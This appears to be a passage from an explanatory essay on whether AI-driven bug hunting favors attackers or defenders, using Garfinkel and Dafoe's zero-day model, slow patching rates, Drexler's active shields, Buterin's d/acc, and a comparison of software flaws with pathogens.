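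Attackers also don't find flaws at random. Suppose a scanner can find 90 of a program's 100 flaws, and defenders fix all 90. The model gives a 35% chance of stopping an attacker who finds ten flaws. But if the attacker uses the same scanner, all ten will already be fixed and the attack will fail. If the attacker has a better tool that finds several of the ten unfixed flaws, the attack will probably succeed. Defenders therefore need to fix a high share of the flaws that attackers are likely to find.

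Attackers also concentrate on a few flaws. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* examined 75.7 million attacks from 2009 to 2012 that used 374 flaws. Fewer than 10% of the flaws accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. Defenders could therefore gain a lot by fixing a few flaws, if they knew which ones. Other fixes may achieve nothing, because attackers never discover some flaws, or discover them only after the software is obsolete (*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, 2023).

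### When both sides search harder

AI helps both attackers and defenders find more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who benefits when both increase their efforts together. In their model, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

Suppose each side finds *x* of a program's *N* flaws at random, and defenders fix everything they find. The attacker's zero-days are the flaws that only the attacker found:

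expected zero-days = *x* × (1 − *x*/*N*)

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more zero-days. As both search more, the defender eventually finds most of the flaws, and few remain that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good because an army can go around it, but doubling the budget may close the gap.

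They list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A full defense at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough resources, defenders can cover every point.
- With fewer resources, they leave gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through a gap, and fails if there are none.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, about 1 missile gets through in an attack of 10, and about 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Greater spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker.

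Counting zero-days makes the later stage look better for defenders than it is, because an attacker may need only one. When both sides find the same number of flaws, the attacker has no zero-day only if both found exactly the same ones. If each side finds 99 of 100 flaws at random, the chance of that is 1%. Defenders need to find almost everything, search much harder than the attacker, or use tools that find the same flaws as the attacker's. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to increase this overlap, which would help defenders. The repeated discoveries in OpenSSL are a small sign that they were right.

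The record of 2026 fits the model badly in one important respect. The model assumes that finding a flaw removes it, but maintainers had patched only 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. If defenders fix only a share *s* of what they find, the formula becomes

expected zero-days = *x* × (1 − *s* × *x*/*N*)

The number of zero-days now starts to fall at some level of effort only if *s* is above one-half. At 12%, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker, who would have 88 zero-days if each side found all 100 flaws. Mozilla fixed the flaws it announced, so Firefox could plausibly reach the stage that favors defenders while many volunteer projects remain far from it. (Maintainers will eventually fix more of the reported flaws, so 12% is too low as a lasting figure.)

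The model predicts an early rise in zero-day attacks. The available counts show no clear rise up to mid-2026, and most of the growth over that period was in attacks on flaws that already had patches. This doesn't refute Garfinkel and Dafoe, since the two sides' efforts were not equal. AI companies gave defenders the strongest models first. Attackers may also have had zero-days that nobody detected. The model leaves out the option of exploiting flaws with available patches, which took attackers less effort.

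Anthropic expects the same sequence, with a risky period when vulnerabilities are found quickly but patched slowly, followed by much safer software. The risky period has begun. How long it lasts depends mainly on how fast people write and install patches.

### Active shields and defensive acceleration

People hoped for automatic protection long before machines could find software flaws. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler worried about tiny machines that could copy themselves and spread through the environment faster than people could respond. He thought treaties would not stop everyone from building them and that no wall would keep them out.

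Drexler proposed defensive machines that would work somewhat like white blood cells, finding dangerous replicators and destroying them. He called such a system an active shield. It would have built-in limits to keep its owners from using it to attack anyone. He recognized that a shield must withstand whatever an intelligent enemy can design, so he proposed holding the arms race in a laboratory. Engineers with automated design tools would build both attacks and defenses there until they had a defense that reliably won, then put it in place before anyone built the real threat.

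AI bug hunting resembles Drexler's laboratory arms race, in that an agent such as Big Sleep attacks a copy of a program so that developers can fix the original. But the same model could help an attacker, so it lacks the built-in limits Drexler wanted. AI companies have to add those limits through safeguards and vetting. Defensive software can also cause harm without an attacker, as when CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled millions of computers.

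Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He thinks technology has mostly made life better, but he wants people to choose technologies that make defense easier relative to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software. He opposes speeding up all technology indiscriminately.

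Buterin also cares about who controls the defense. The "d" in d/acc can stand for decentralized and democratic as well as defensive. A government that watches everyone might stop many attacks, but it would have to decide who is dangerous, and it could abuse that power. A vaccine or a lock protects people without anyone having to judge who is dangerous.

A free software patch fits Buterin's idea well, because anyone can install it and nobody can use it to spy on a rival. Restricted access to the strongest models fits less well, because a company decides who counts as a defender. Publishing the models would remove that control but also give attackers access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that the advantage shrinks when fixes are hard to spread. It tentatively predicts that publishing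 ever more capable AI models will favor attackers.

### From software to pathogens

Drexler and Buterin both had more than computers in mind. The threat people most often raise is a dangerous pathogen, which differs from a software flaw in five ways that affect how quickly a defense can work.

| | Software flaw | Dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test of success | A machine reruns the attack on the patched program in seconds | Testing a vaccine in people takes months or longer |
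| Access to the design | Developers have the source code and can change it | Scientists can read the pathogen's genes but can't redesign the human body |
| Free copying of the fix | Another copy costs almost nothing | Factories must make every dose, and someone has to deliver it |
| Reversibility | Operators can usually go back to the old version | Nobody can undo a vaccination or recall a pathogen |
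| Who must consent | One administrator may decide for thousands of machines | Regulators approve a vaccine, and usually each person decides whether to take it |

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much these differences matter. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorized it that December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. An AI that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved a few days out of eleven months. AI could save more time by predicting which candidates will fail or by making trials and factories more efficient, but people would still have to wait to see whether a vaccine was safe and effective.

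A better AI may also help defenders less in biology than in software. In software, a stronger model can usually find the flaws that a weaker one finds, and developers can then remove them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. The paper describes biotechnology as especially favorable to attackers.

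Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but their conditions suggest where defenders might do better. Nobody can prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen, so trying to counter each one with a targeted medicine looks hopeless. Clean indoor air is more promising, because filters and suitable ultraviolet lamps can reduce the spread of many airborne pathogens, including unidentified ones. They work somewhat like a browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from unknown flaws. A building's owner can install them without asking every visitor to take medicine, and can remove them if they cause trouble. But they cost money in every building and do little against diseases that spread through food or touch.

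### An easy test or a hard one?

Software is arguably an unusually easy place to try fast defense. Developers own the design, machines can test a fix within minutes, and copies are free. AI companies also gave defenders the strongest models months before selling them widely. Even so, most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported had no known patch after seven months, and many hospitals use devices that nobody will ever fix. If defenders can't keep up under such favorable conditions, they should expect more trouble where a fix needs factories and trials.

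Failures in software are also easier to recover from. A company that loses a week's work to an attack can restore its files and improve its defenses, and other companies can learn from what happened. Defenders can suffer many such attacks and still gain the advantage in the long run. A pathogen that kills millions of people may leave no time to learn from the first failure. On this view, even complete success in software would be little evidence that active shields could handle the worst biological threats.

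The opposite argument is that software is unusually hard to defend. An exploit is as easy to copy as a patch, and an attacker can send it around the world within minutes. Attackers can practice in private on their own copy of a program, then strike from a country that won't arrest them. By contrast, someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and risks being infected. Governments can watch for suspicious orders of synthetic DNA, but they can't control the supply of ordinary computers in the same way.

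Software defenders also have to protect a target that keeps changing. Developers add new flaws to thousands of products every day, while the human body stays much the same. Pathogens do change, which is why flu vaccines need regular updates. Attackers can also study a patch to learn how to break into machines that lack it, whereas a vaccine reveals much less about how to make a disease. Software defenders could therefore fail for reasons that mostly don't apply to biology.

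The two arguments mostly concern different parts of the problem. Software fixes are easy to produce and check, so success at automated repair is weak evidence that AI could produce a cure quickly. Attacks on software also take few resources and happen often, which makes a flood of exploits weak evidence that many people could make a pathogen.

The delay in getting people to accept a fix is more likely to occur outside software too, because it depends less on the technology. Operators have to weigh the certain burden of a change, such as a server patch or a new air filter, against a threat they may never face. A visible emergency can lead people to accept a fix sooner. About half the world's people received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine within a year of the first authorizations, although every dose had to be manufactured and injected, usually with the recipient's consent.
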